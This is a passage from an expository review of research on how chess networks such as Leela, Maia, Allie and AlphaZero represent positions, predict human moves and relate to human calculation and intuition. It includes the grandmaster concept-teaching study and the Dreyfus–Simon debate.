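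The same method traced a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by a rook mate on h4. Features for a rook attack were active on h4, and other features carried that information to g6. This agrees with Jenner and colleagues' account, although the network and method were different.

### A missed mate in one

The most detailed case in that study is a failure. White can give checkmate by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen from h3. Black's king on h8 can't take the queen, because White's bishop on d3 protects it. The king can't move away either, because the queen covers g8 and Black's own knight occupies g7. The knight also blocks Black's rook on f7 from capturing the queen.

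Leela gave this mating move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7. The features show that the network did represent the relevant facts. Three of them carried the bishop's protection from d3 to h7, and cutting that connection lowered the mating move's probability from 28.8% to 23.4%. Another feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its row, and it was correctly active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended that square too, the mating move's probability fell to 9.3%.

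A white pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, was suppressing the mating move. Removing the pawn raised the move's probability to 91.7%, and leaving it in place but deleting the feature that registers it had almost the same effect (90.6%). The researchers conclude that the pawn makes White's position appear well defended and so makes the network more cautious, much as Sandmann and colleagues found in their puzzles. The pawn undoubtedly affects the move's probability, but this explanation is less certain, because altering the features that should carry the effect shifted the probabilities by only two to four percentage points.

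Such misses are rare. On 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles, the network was right 99.6% of the time.

### Look-ahead without a search tree

The experiments show that, on the selected puzzles, the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, which is a reasonable definition of look-ahead. How much this contributes to ordinary play is unknown. The filters removed most puzzles because a tiny network could solve them, and a typical position in a game has no single winning line. Patching is also difficult in such positions because researchers have to know which future squares to alter. Jenner and colleagues say they do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

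The results also don't show whether Leela works out the rook's move to h4 from the way rooks move, or has learned that a knight sacrifice in front of a cornered king goes with a rook on the h-file. In the second case, the future move would be part of a stored pattern, rather like the moves that chunks and templates suggest to a master. Cruz accepts that his experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The rook heads suggest some calculation, because they trace what a piece would attack from a square it hasn't reached yet, but the dependence on particular patterns of captures points towards stored patterns.

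Representing a few future moves is different from searching a minimax tree, which requires comparing the opponent's possible replies. In these puzzles the reply is close to forced, so there is little to compare, and patching activations on the reply's square has no clear effect of its own. Nobody has yet shown that Leela's network rejects a tempting move because it has found the one reply that refutes it.

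The network also differs from a full search on longer mates. The newer Leela network solved 97.0% of mates in two, 89.0% in three, 77.6% in four and 70.7% in five, whereas a minimax program that searches nine plies would find all of them.

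## Networks trained to predict human moves

Leela's network learned to find good moves, so its mistakes reveal little about how people choose moves. Researchers have also trained networks on human games to predict the move a person will play, good or bad, which allows a direct test of the two accounts of human play. If players rely mostly on recognition, a network that chooses in a single pass should predict their moves well. If they also calculate, adding a search should improve the predictions, especially for strong players with plenty of time.

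### Maia and the weakened engines

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine networks based on AlphaZero's design. Each network learned from 12 million Lichess games between players in one rating band, and the bands range from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999. The policy output learned to predict the next human move rather than the result of a search, and the move it ranks first is Maia's prediction.

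For each band, the researchers tested the networks on about 500,000 positions from 10,000 other games. They left out the first ten plies, which many players know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. A program scored a point when its first choice matched the move the person played.

The researchers also tested how well Stockfish predicted human moves when limited to between 1 and 15 plies of search. Chess websites often weaken engines this way to give ordinary players a fair game. Stockfish matched only 33–41% of the moves. A depth of 5 did worse than a depth of 1, and the deepest searches best predicted players at almost every level, despite playing far better chess than those players. Every version also matched strong players more often than weak ones. Weak players evidently don't choose moves the way a shallow minimax search does, even though limiting the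 depth makes an engine easier to beat.

Leela did better, predicting up to 46% of human moves, but no version of it was especially good at predicting players of a particular level. Maia's best accuracy ranged from 50.8% for the network trained on the lowest rating band to 52.9% for the one trained on the highest. Each Maia network was most accurate for players at or near the level it was trained on, and Maia also predicted people's blunders better than Leela did.

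Comparing Maia with engines doesn't isolate the effect of search, because engines are designed to play the best move, while Maia is trained to predict human moves. Leela's network is similar to Maia's, so much of the gap between them probably comes from the training games. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested the effect of search more directly by adding tree search to Maia. With ten simulations per move, accuracy fell by 5–10 percentage points, and further simulations made no difference. This suggests that recognition alone models human play better than recognition combined with search.

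Adding the preceding twelve plies to Maia's input raised its accuracy by about three percentage points. This information is almost irrelevant to textbook minimax, since the best move depends on the current position, apart from details such as castling rights and repetitions. People's moves seem to depend on earlier moves too, perhaps because players are following a plan or still attending to the same part of the board.

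### One network for every rating

The nine Maia networks were trained separately, so one may find the right move in a position, the next may blunder, and the one after that may find it again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. Maia-2's probability for the correct move rose steadily with the rating setting in 27% of sampled positions, compared with about 1% for the original networks. Its average accuracy at predicting human moves across three groups of players was 53.25%, compared with 51.39% for the best single Maia network and 40.43% for Stockfish at depth 15.

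Maia-3 is the human-prediction version of Chessformer, the transformer design that also strengthened Leela. Monroe and colleagues report that, without search, it correctly predicts 57.1% of human moves on a set of 884,049 positions from blitz games. On the same positions, Maia-2 scored 52.0%. The original Maia scored 51.6%, using whichever of its nine networks was closest to the player's rating. A version of Maia-3 with about as many parameters as Maia-2 still reached 56.6%, though Maia-2 may have been at a disadvantage because it had learned from slower games.

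No predictor could approach 100% accuracy, because players of the same strength choose different moves, and the same person may choose differently on another day. A network can also look ahead without running a search. Leela's transformer represents future moves within a single pass in some puzzles, and Maia-3 may do the same. Maia-3's accuracy is therefore good evidence that a fast, fixed computation can predict most human moves, but weaker evidence that people don't calculate.

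### When search helps

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, overturned the finding that search makes Maia worse. They used the original Maia networks with 50 simulations per move but varied how closely the search followed the human policy. At each step, the search explores the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

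Here Q is the move's average value so far, P is Maia's probability that a person would play it, N is the number of simulations from this position, and n is the number of those that tried this move. The constant c sets the weight of the human policy. Suppose the search has tried two moves eight times each. Maia gives the first a probability of 60% and the second 20%, but their values are 0.1 and 0.4. With c = 5, the totals are 1.43 and 0.84, so the search next tries the first move, which people are more likely to play. With c = 0.5, the totals are 0.23 and 0.44, so it tries the second, which has the higher value.

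These are the percentages of human moves predicted at each setting:

| Players' rating band | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |

A search that stays close to the human policy improves the predictions slightly, while one that relies on its own value estimates makes them worse. This probably explains most of the conflict with the earlier result, but it may not explain all of it, since even the worst setting here worsened the predictions by less than four points.

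The best gain from search rises from 0.2 points in the 1100 band to 1.1 in the 1900 band, and also depends on the time available. In the 1900 band, search added 0.8 points in three-minute games, 1.7 in ten-minute games and 2.2 in games with 15 minutes plus 15 seconds per move. In the 1500 band, the corresponding gains were 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7. The figures for the slowest games are uncertain by about half a point, but the overall pattern is consistent with people calculating more when they are stronger and have more time.

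*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a network trained on 91 million blitz games to predict the next move, the result and how many seconds the player would spend. Its predicted times correlated with the real times at about 0.70. In the adaptive version, the number of search simulations is proportional to the predicted thinking time and averages 50.

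Search raised Allie's overall accuracy only from 55.7% to 55.9%, and the gain appeared at ratings of about 2300 and above. On the same positions, Maia-3 later scored 1.2 points higher than Allie with search, and its lead grew with the players' ratings. A better single-pass network therefore improved the predictions more than search had. The rating at which search starts to help also seems to depend on the network, since search helped the weaker Maia networks predict the moves of players rated well below 2300.

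Search made a much larger difference when Allie had to play whole games. Zhang and colleagues had several versions play 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. A version that matched its opponents perfectly would perform at their rating:

| Version of Allie | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players | Average gap from opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
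| Policy, sampled by probability | 1134 | 2136 | 127 |
| Policy, always the top move | 1799 | 2260 | 328 |
| Fixed search | 1180 | 2318 | 80 |
| Adaptive search | 1196 | 2528 | 49 |

Without search, Allie predicted strong players' moves fairly well but played hundreds of rating points below them. Average accuracy doesn't reveal this weakness because one blunder can lose a game even if every other move is typical of a strong player. Sampling moves from the policy doesn't fully explain the blunders, since Allie was still 240 points short when it always played the top move. This is the best evidence in these studies that, at least for this network, a single pass leaves out something that strong players do.

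Allie's adaptive search outperformed fixed search by 210 points against the strongest opponents, with the same average computation. Calculating more where people stop to think evidently improves play, which fits the finding that players spend longer on positions where calculation helps more. But the two versions predicted human moves equally well, so the gain in strength doesn't show that Allie's search resembles human calculation.

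### Predicting the very best players

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) combines Maia-3 with Stockfish. Maia-3 proposes 16 moves, Stockfish scores them, and a small third network learns how much those scores should change Maia-3's probabilities. Carlson measures the improvement with −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the move the player made. If a model raises p from 40% to 50%, −ln p falls from 0.92 to 0.69, a reduction of 24%.

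| Player's rating | Reduction compared with Maia-3 | Positions given Stockfish scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2500–2600 | 0.5% | Rapid games only |
| 2600–2700 | 0.6% | Rapid games only |
| 2700–2800 | 0.6% | Rapid games only |
| 2800–2900 | 4.3% | All |
| 2900–3000 | 12.0% | All |
| Above 3000 | 21.9% | All |

Carlson began supplying Stockfish's scores for every position at a rating of 2800. Rapid games make up only about 6% of the positions from players above 2500, so the model had almost no search results to use in the lower three bands, and none below 2500. The jump in the table at 2800 therefore can't show where search starts to matter. The continued rise above 2800 is more informative, because all three of those groups had scores.

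In blitz games by players rated above 3000, adding Stockfish's scores raised the share of moves predicted from 60.1% to 66.1%. Carlson trained the versions with and without the scores on the same data, so extra training on elite games can't account for the gain. This group contained only 105 people, but the predictions improved for 91% of them. Carlson removed engine accounts and accounts that had broken Lichess's rules, which had supplied at least three quarters of the positions at this level. Any undetected cheating that remained would make Stockfish seem better at predicting human moves than it is.

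The improvement was largest, at 41%, where Maia-3's top-ranked move lost to a tactic and the player had avoided that move. Carlson takes this as evidence of human calculation. However, Stockfish's scores show only which moves are good, and elite players could avoid the bad ones by recognising the danger at a glance. The same problem affects the gains with Maia and Allie, because any information that favours better moves will help predict people who play better moves. A fairer test would compare search with a single-pass network that evaluates the same moves equally well.

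The effect of slow play is ambiguous in the same way, since people make fewer mistakes when they have more time. So far, the gains from search are clearest for strong players and, in the rating bands around 1500 and 1900, for slower games. Nearly all of these games allowed at most 15 minutes plus a few seconds per move, much less than the tournament games de Groot's players imagined. Blitz and rapid games favour recognition, so these studies probably understate the role of calculation in serious play.

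### What the skill setting changes

A network can imitate a weak player by failing to represent what matters on the board, or by representing it and still choosing a weak move. *Playing Dumb* tests these possibilities in Maia-2 by keeping the position and the network fixed and changing only the rating setting.

The researchers collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blundered at the lowest skill setting but chose the best move from some higher setting upward. They trained linear probes for 172 concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. Average accuracy was about 96% at every setting, and each concept's accuracy typically varied by only about half a percentage point. Probes trained at one setting also worked well at the others. Maia-2 thus appears to represent much the same information about the board whether it imitates a beginner or a strong club player.

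Maia-2's design makes this less surprising. The rating enters only after several layers have processed the board, so simple facts may be readable before the rating can affect them. Tang and colleagues had probed Maia-2 earlier and found that some concepts became easier to read as the rating setting rose. These included Stockfish's overall score for a middlegame position and its bonuses and penalties for White's pieces. Whether the player had two bishops or could capture the queen did not become easier to read. The two studies are compatible if the skill setting doesn't change how the network represents basic facts but does change the broader judgement it computes from them.

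To test whether the low-skill activations could support better moves, the researchers retrained only the output layer, which turns activations into move probabilities. In the lowest band, below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. An output layer trained only on activations from the highest skill setting still reached 80.0%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on training with low-skill examples. The earlier layers were unchanged, so the low-skill activations must already have contained the information needed for the better moves.

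Much of the improvement comes from the design of the test. The researchers selected positions that Maia-2 got wrong at its lowest skill setting, which guaranteed a poor starting score. They also trained a separate output layer for each of 71 concepts, using only positions where that concept mattered. Choosing the layer that matches a position therefore gives the model a hint, a little like telling a player that a puzzle involves a threatened rook. When the researchers applied an output layer to positions about other concepts, it generally did worse than the original layer. The result shows that the low-skill activations still contain useful information, but one new output layer wouldn't necessarily make the model play like an expert at that setting.

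A second experiment strengthened internal features associated with the relevant concept without changing the output layer. This raised the share of best moves in the lowest band to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features. The effect was smaller than in the first experiment, but it shows that giving a concept more influence can change the move even without retraining.

### Deeper layers at higher ratings

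Litman measured Maia-3's shift towards deeper layers at higher ratings as a change in average depth, weighted by how much each attention head affects the move:

Average depth = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

If heads in layer 2 have a total effect of 3 and heads in layer 6 an effect of 1, the average depth is (2 × 3 + 6 × 1)/4 = 3. If the effect in layer 6 then grows to 3, the average rises to 4, although the effect in layer 2 hasn't changed.

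Maia-3 shows a similar pattern. Between the rating settings of 700 and 2500, forks by pawns, rooks and bishops shift by 0.52 to 0.55 of a layer, while knight forks shift by 0.88. One head in an early layer contributes roughly the same amount at every setting, but two deeper heads become four to eight times more influential for knight forks. At least one of these deeper heads seems to follow how the knight moves. Higher settings therefore appear to add specialised processing to a basic computation that all levels share.

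Litman notes that this shift to deeper layers goes in the same direction as human planning depth, which increases with expertise. The resemblance is loose, because a layer is a stage of computation, not a move into the future. If deeper layers meant longer look-ahead, longer mates should shift more, but mates in one, two and three shifted by similar amounts. Even quiet moves and blunders shifted deeper. Roughly half to two thirds of the shift for forks occurred between the rating settings of 700 and 1100, far below the ratings at which search most improves predictions.

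### The same move from different knowledge

Very different methods can predict human moves about equally well. GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, correctly predicted 53.7% of the moves in Zhang and colleagues' test, more than the original Maia. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple models built on strategies from a textbook beat Maia on opening moves. These systems can't all choose moves as people do, so predictive accuracy alone is a poor guide to how people think.

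Some agreement with human moves is also easy to achieve. If a player has just lost a piece and can take one back, a minimax program, a network and a beginner may all recapture, each for a different reason. Maia predicted human moves more accurately in positions where one move was much better than the rest, and in many such positions that move is obvious. Blunders are a more demanding test, but Maia-2 can apparently reproduce a beginner's blunder while encoding the threat the beginner overlooked.

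It is less clear that the beginner lacks this knowledge. People often know what a threat is and still miss one, and practice in the four-in-a-row game made players overlook fewer features. A network that detects a threat but gives it too little weight might resemble a careless player in that respect. But novices, even when told what to look for, mixed up tactical motifs that club players sorted correctly, so some of their errors probably come from missing knowledge.

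Maia-2 may also encode more than a novice knows, because the same network has to predict players at every level. The original Maia networks would make a better comparison, since the one trained on the 1100 rating band never had to predict the moves of stronger players. Researchers could probe it for threats in positions where players of that rating often blunder, then show the same positions to human players and ask which pieces are in danger.

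## Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero may encode ideas that even the best players miss, just as Maia-2 can encode a threat that the beginner it imitates overlooks. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas in AlphaZero's activations and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. Probes could not have found these ideas, because a probe needs a concept that someone has already defined.

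### Extracting a concept without a name

The researchers started with positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the network, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. The stronger version probably learned the concepts behind these differences late in training, so they are unlikely to be elementary.

For each position, they ran AlphaZero's tree search and compared the line it chose with one it had examined and rated lower. They dropped pairs with similar ratings, where the choice might have been arbitrary. For the rest, they looked for a direction in the activations, which is a list of weights **v** that solves this problem:

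minimise Σ |vᵢ| so that **v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻ for every t

Here **z**ₜ⁺ is one layer's activations t plies into the chosen line, and **z**ₜ⁻ is its activations at the same point in the rejected line. Suppose the layer had only two activations, with values (3, 1) and then (4, 2) along the chosen line, and (1, 1) and then (2, 5) along the rejected one. Weights of (1, 0) satisfy the condition because they give 3 against 1 and then 4 against 2. Weights of (0, 1) fail at the second step, where they give 2 against 5. Minimising the sum keeps most weights at zero, which makes the direction sparse. Setting every weight to zero would also satisfy the condition as written, so a working version needs a minimum gap.

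One pair of lines is consistent with many possible directions, so the researchers narrowed them down by adding rejected lines that branch off later in the chosen line. They also reversed the inequality to find plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece.

### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

Many of these directions fit only one position or match something people already know. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues collected more positions, which they call prototypes, that satisfied the same inequalities. They then picked an earlier AlphaZero checkpoint whose preferred move matched the final network's in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained this checkpoint, the student, to match the final network's policy output on some prototypes and tested it on the rest.

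Student networks learned much faster from prototypes than from positions chosen at random from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought them to a level that had taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

Training on prototypes also improved the students' choices in random positions more than training on random positions did. The prototypes may therefore be good teaching material in general, whether or not a single idea connects them.

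The novelty filter compared AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. The researchers ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and found the main directions along which each set of activations varied. They then tried to rebuild each concept's direction from k of the human set and from k of the AlphaZero set:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

A concept passed only if this value was positive for every k tested. The filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

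In the last layer of the main network, AlphaZero's games also varied along more independent directions than human games did (8,269 against 7,857). The raw input had no such excess. Schut and colleagues take this as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something human games lack. But the network learned from AlphaZero's games, so it may distinguish positions of that kind more finely. Human games also record only what people played, and a grandmaster may know an idea but rarely get the chance to use it, or reject it after calculating.

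### The queen retreat to c1

In one prototype, White's queen and rooks stand ready to attack Black's weakened king on f8. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook (Rxh5). According to *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, the 2023 preprint of the study, a grandmaster chose this move too. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 and regroups its pieces on the queenside, the other half of the board.

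Schut and colleagues report that this is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. It looks wrong because it eases the pressure on the king and takes many moves, which gives Black time to reorganise. They describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any short label oversimplifies it.

A player could find Qc1 by calculating that the attack after Rxh5 doesn't break through and then looking elsewhere, or by recognising a type of position in which switching sides works better than attacking. The study aimed to teach something like the second skill by showing players several positions that call for the same idea.

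### The four grandmasters

All four players had held a world championship title. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round of testing.

The grandmasters first solved puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the two tests at random and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept. According to the preprint, the players worked at home and had two hours for the first test, one hour to study the solutions and two hours for the last test. A correct move with the wrong reasoning counted as a mistake, which guards against lucky guesses but relies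 on the markers' judgement.

| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's moves | Afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Every player improved, though the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

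If every puzzle were independent, chance would produce an overall difference this large about 2% of the time. But puzzles on the same concept are related, and counting concepts instead of puzzles gives weaker evidence. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because whole-number changes with this pattern of rises and falls can't give one much below 0.3. Schut and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and say that firm statistical conclusions need a larger one.

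### What the players may have learned

The study had no control group, so the improvement could have come from something other than the concepts. After the second stage, the players knew that the answers were often quiet, strange-looking moves, and they could have looked for such moves in the final test without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely look for unusual ideas. Their experiment with student networks did include a control comparison. A future human study could add one by having a second group of grandmasters study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the same final test.

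The players may also have improved through practice, since they had already spent two hours on this kind of puzzle. The final puzzles may have been easier too, because randomly splitting so few puzzles doesn't guarantee equal difficulty. Kramnik had already studied AlphaZero's games for McGrath and colleagues, so at least one player knew its style. The published scores are anonymous, so nobody outside the study can tell whether this helped him.

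Another puzzle shows how hard it is to separate knowing a concept from calculating well. White can develop a bishop directly to e3, as the grandmaster did. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, which provokes Black to push a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The only difference is the pawn's position, which matters in a line where White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White stands better in that line if the pawn is on h6 but is losing if it is still on h7.

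The blog post argues that grandmasters already know the idea of provoking a weakness, and probably missed the move because they calculate less well than AlphaZero. The line supports this view, since White doesn't allow the queen to be captured until the ninth ply, about as far as the longest lines that Gobet's Swiss masters mentioned. But this player solved none of four puzzles on the concept before seeing the solutions, and two of four afterwards. People are unlikely to get much better at calculating in an hour, but knowing which lines deserve attention can help them use the ability they already have more effectively.

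In the other published puzzle for this concept, White advances a pawn in front of its own king to open the position. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common, so they compared the concept's direction with those of known concepts and found links to space and to recapturing pieces. These links are too general for a player to use in deciding when to provoke a pawn or expose a king.

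AlphaZero's search further complicates the comparison with human perception. The search supplied both the chosen and rejected lines that define each concept and the correct answers to the puzzles. A concept may therefore summarise what AlphaZero finds by calculating rather than what its network recognises in a single pass. The teachability test partly addresses this objection. The student networks learned from the final network's policy output and chose their moves without search, so some of the knowledge must fit into a single pass. But the grandmasters had seven to ten minutes per puzzle, long enough to calculate extensively. Showing them new positions for a few seconds would better test whether they had learned to recognise the concepts at sight.

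### Why strong players might miss these moves

Schut and colleagues suggest that people have fixed expectations about which concepts matter in a position, how much they matter and how they combine. AlphaZero formed its own associations from self-play, so it can combine familiar ideas more freely. For instance, it puts less weight on material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. On this account, a grandmaster looking at the Qc1 position sees an exposed king and thinks of attacking, even though they would understand a regrouping manoeuvre in another position.

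The players' comments fit this explanation. They called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" but also "not natural", and one summarised a plan accurately after seeing it. Research on the Einstellung effect also shows that a familiar idea can hide a better one from strong players. However, the study didn't measure anyone's expectations, and weaker calculation would produce many of the same mistakes. Researchers could test the explanation with the Einstellung design, by changing the Qc1 position slightly so that Rxh5 is impossible. If expectations are the problem, grandmasters should then find the queen retreat more easily.

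Schut and colleagues also note that people play to beat a particular opponent, who may be tired or short of time, while AlphaZero learned to play as well as possible. A direct attack that gives up a theoretical advantage may be a good practical choice against a person. Some of the players' disagreements with AlphaZero may therefore reflect different aims rather than missing knowledge.

### What successful teaching would show

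If a controlled study confirmed the result, it would show that experts can learn at least some of the knowledge in AlphaZero's network that is missing from their own games. The overlap between human and network concepts would then depend partly on experience, so people could enlarge it. This would count against the view that anything probes don't detect in a strong network must be alien to human thought. The study wouldn't show how large the overlap could become, because the filters had already removed nearly all the candidate concepts, including those that another network couldn't learn.

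A player who chooses the same move as the network may still represent the position differently. A grandmaster might get Qc1 right by remembering that AlphaZero tends to switch play from one side of the board to the other. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on having AI systems teach people how the systems work, proposes a stricter test. After studying a concept, a person predicts its value in new examples, and researchers compare the predictions with the machine's. In chess, players would have to tell positions that fit a concept from those that don't, including some with equally surprising best moves. Schut and colleagues' study didn't require this, because all the final puzzles belonged to concepts the player had just studied.

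### Learning from neural engines without a look inside

Players had begun to study AlphaZero's games years before this experiment. *When Magnus met AlphaZero* (Nielsen, 2019), written by the head of Magnus Carlsen's analytical team, describes how the world champion drew on the games and on *Game Changer*, a book about them by Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan. Carlsen said he had become "a very different player in terms of style", and also credited the grandmaster Daniil Dubov.

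One of the book's themes is pushing the h-pawn up to the enemy king to restrict it. Carlsen did this against Shakhriyar Mamedyarov in 2019, giving up a pawn elsewhere and fixing his h-pawn on h6. Nielsen considered Mamedyarov strategically lost, even though he was a pawn up and faced no immediate threat. Mamedyarov escaped with a draw. Two months earlier, Mamedyarov could have pushed his own h-pawn in the same way against Carlsen, but he played a conventional move. Neither the live commentators nor the players at their press conference paid attention to the alternative.

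Another theme is the number of squares available to the king. Against Levon Aronian, Carlsen castled queenside in a position where White had always castled kingside. The queenside was more open, and his king had four squares there, while Black's had two. Carlsen seems to have applied a general idea rather than copied a move. Nielsen knew Carlsen's preparation well, but he chose the games to illustrate AlphaZero's influence.

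The h-pawn attack also spread among other players. ChessBase's *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)* reports that one such line against the Grünfeld defence became much more popular from 2019, as top players adopted neural engines, although the idea was not new. This popularity is weak evidence that players came to see positions differently, because they can memorise an engine's opening moves without understanding them.

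If neural engines had improved human judgement more broadly, it should show in the quality of ordinary moves. In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) compared 11.6 million moves from tournament games between 1985 and 2021 with Stockfish's choices. The moves came from the 20 highest-rated players of each year, the top 20 juniors, the top 20 players over 65, and their opponents. Quality mostly rose steadily over the period. Juniors improved sharply in the late 1990s, when powerful computers and the internet became widely available, but neural engines had no significant effect on the best players. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, an analysis of 2.8 million elite decisions, had reported a substantial gain from neural engines, so the result seems to depend on the data or the method.

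The larger study gives little reason to think that the best players have learned much from neural engines. However, it ended only two years after *Game Changer* appeared, and an average over all moves could miss a change in style or in a few unusual decisions.

The evidence from Go is clearer. Bilalić and colleagues describe research in which the quality of professionals' moves stayed fairly stable until a free neural engine appeared in early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in under two years. Younger players gained the most. Another study compared Korean players doing military service, who had no access to the engine, with peers who did. Only the peers improved significantly, which makes the engine a much more likely cause than a general rise in standards. The games may differ because chess players had been training with engines stronger than themselves since the early 2000s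 and had less left to gain.

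## Textbook search or expert perception as the standard for comparison

Researchers who call a chess network human-like or alien don't always say what they are comparing it with. Philosophers and psychologists were arguing about what standard to judge chess programs by half a century before AlphaZero.

### Zeroing in and counting out

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) discussed the protocol of a chess player who noticed that an opponent's rook was undefended and then worked through moves that might exploit this. Dreyfus called the first step "zeroing in" and the second "counting out". He thought the player could not have found the rook by checking each piece and its possible defenders in turn, because people consider fewer than 100 positions per move and this player still had many positions to examine after noticing the rook.

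Dreyfus also doubted that the player had counted quickly and unconsciously. If unconscious counting were fast and accurate, it should continue until the best move came to mind, and slow conscious analysis would be unnecessary. If it were inaccurate, repeating the same process consciously should help little. He concluded that zeroing in is a different process, in which cues from all over the board make one area look promising or dangerous. He believed that digital computers could only count, and that zeroing in would require an entirely different kind of machine, of which the human brain was the only existing example.

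In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the computer scientist Seymour Papert accused Dreyfus of treating his own failure to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none could exist. Herbert Simon, the co-author of chunking theory, explained intuition as simply recognition. In his view, a familiar chunk brings a move to mind, and the move feels like insight because players are aware of it but not of the cues that produced it. A program can also store links between patterns and moves.

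Gobet and Chassy, in *Expertise and Intuition*, find weaknesses in both theories. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later argued that experts can play fluently without time to analyse. Their evidence was an informal game in which an international master had to add up numbers while playing and still held his own against a slightly weaker master. But in a controlled experiment by Robbins and colleagues, a second task that occupied players' working memory made their moves substantially worse. The Dreyfus brothers criticised Simon's theory for not explaining how a player picks a move when the several chunks in a position may each suggest a different one. CHUMP, a program that Gobet co-wrote, favours the move suggested by the most patterns, and by the patterns that most often went with that move in master games. It shows that a program can choose moves by recognition alone, but it played weakly.

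Later programs are stronger evidence against Dreyfus's view of computers than against his view of people. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov largely by "counting out", or searching through possible moves, so strong play doesn't require "zeroing in" on promising ones. AlphaZero's policy output does something much like zeroing in, and it runs on digital hardware. The Dreyfus brothers also held that experts store a position as a whole that can't be broken into parts. Researchers can use probes to decode many separate concepts from AlphaZero's activations, which is closer to Simon's view, but this is an inference about networks and doesn't settle how people store positions.

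### What each standard offers

The main advantage of minimax is that it defines exactly what a correct calculation must contain. To prove that White can mate in two, a player needs a first move and then a mating answer to every legal reply, though one move may answer several replies. A network that represents only the most likely line may find the right move, but it hasn't done this calculation.

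Minimax is also a specific algorithm that researchers can look for in a network. Suppose a move allows three replies, leading to positions worth 0.8, 0.6 and −0.9 to the player who made it. Minimax values the move at −0.9, while an average gives about 0.17. If the 0.8 changes to 0.3, the minimax value stays at −0.9 but the average falls to 0. If researchers could find these three values in a network's activations, they could alter one and see which rule the output follows. The experiments on Leela have located future moves, but not the values of competing replies.

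Minimax makes definite predictions only once someone has fixed the depth and the evaluation function, and nobody meets the standard of unlimited minimax. Gobet and Chassy describe a comparison of grandmasters' play with databases that contain the perfect move for every position in certain endings. In the ending of king and queen against king and rook, which textbooks treat as elementary, even world-class grandmasters took on average four times as long to win as the perfect line. In many cases they would only have drawn. Falling short of exact calculation is therefore not evidence that a player differs from a human expert.

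Expert perception has the opposite strengths. It describes what people actually do, and a single pass through a network resembles a glance more than a long calculation, because the amount of processing is fixed and the network can't go back to try another line. Hopfield (2006), in *Searching for memories, Sudoku, implicit check-bits*, notes that people can recognise a familiar face in about 150 milliseconds. By one estimate, this leaves no time for signals to travel back from later visual areas to earlier ones. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, suggests that one-way image networks correspond better to this fast, early vision than to slower, more flexible thought. Neither paper is about chess networks, so applying the idea to them is an inference.

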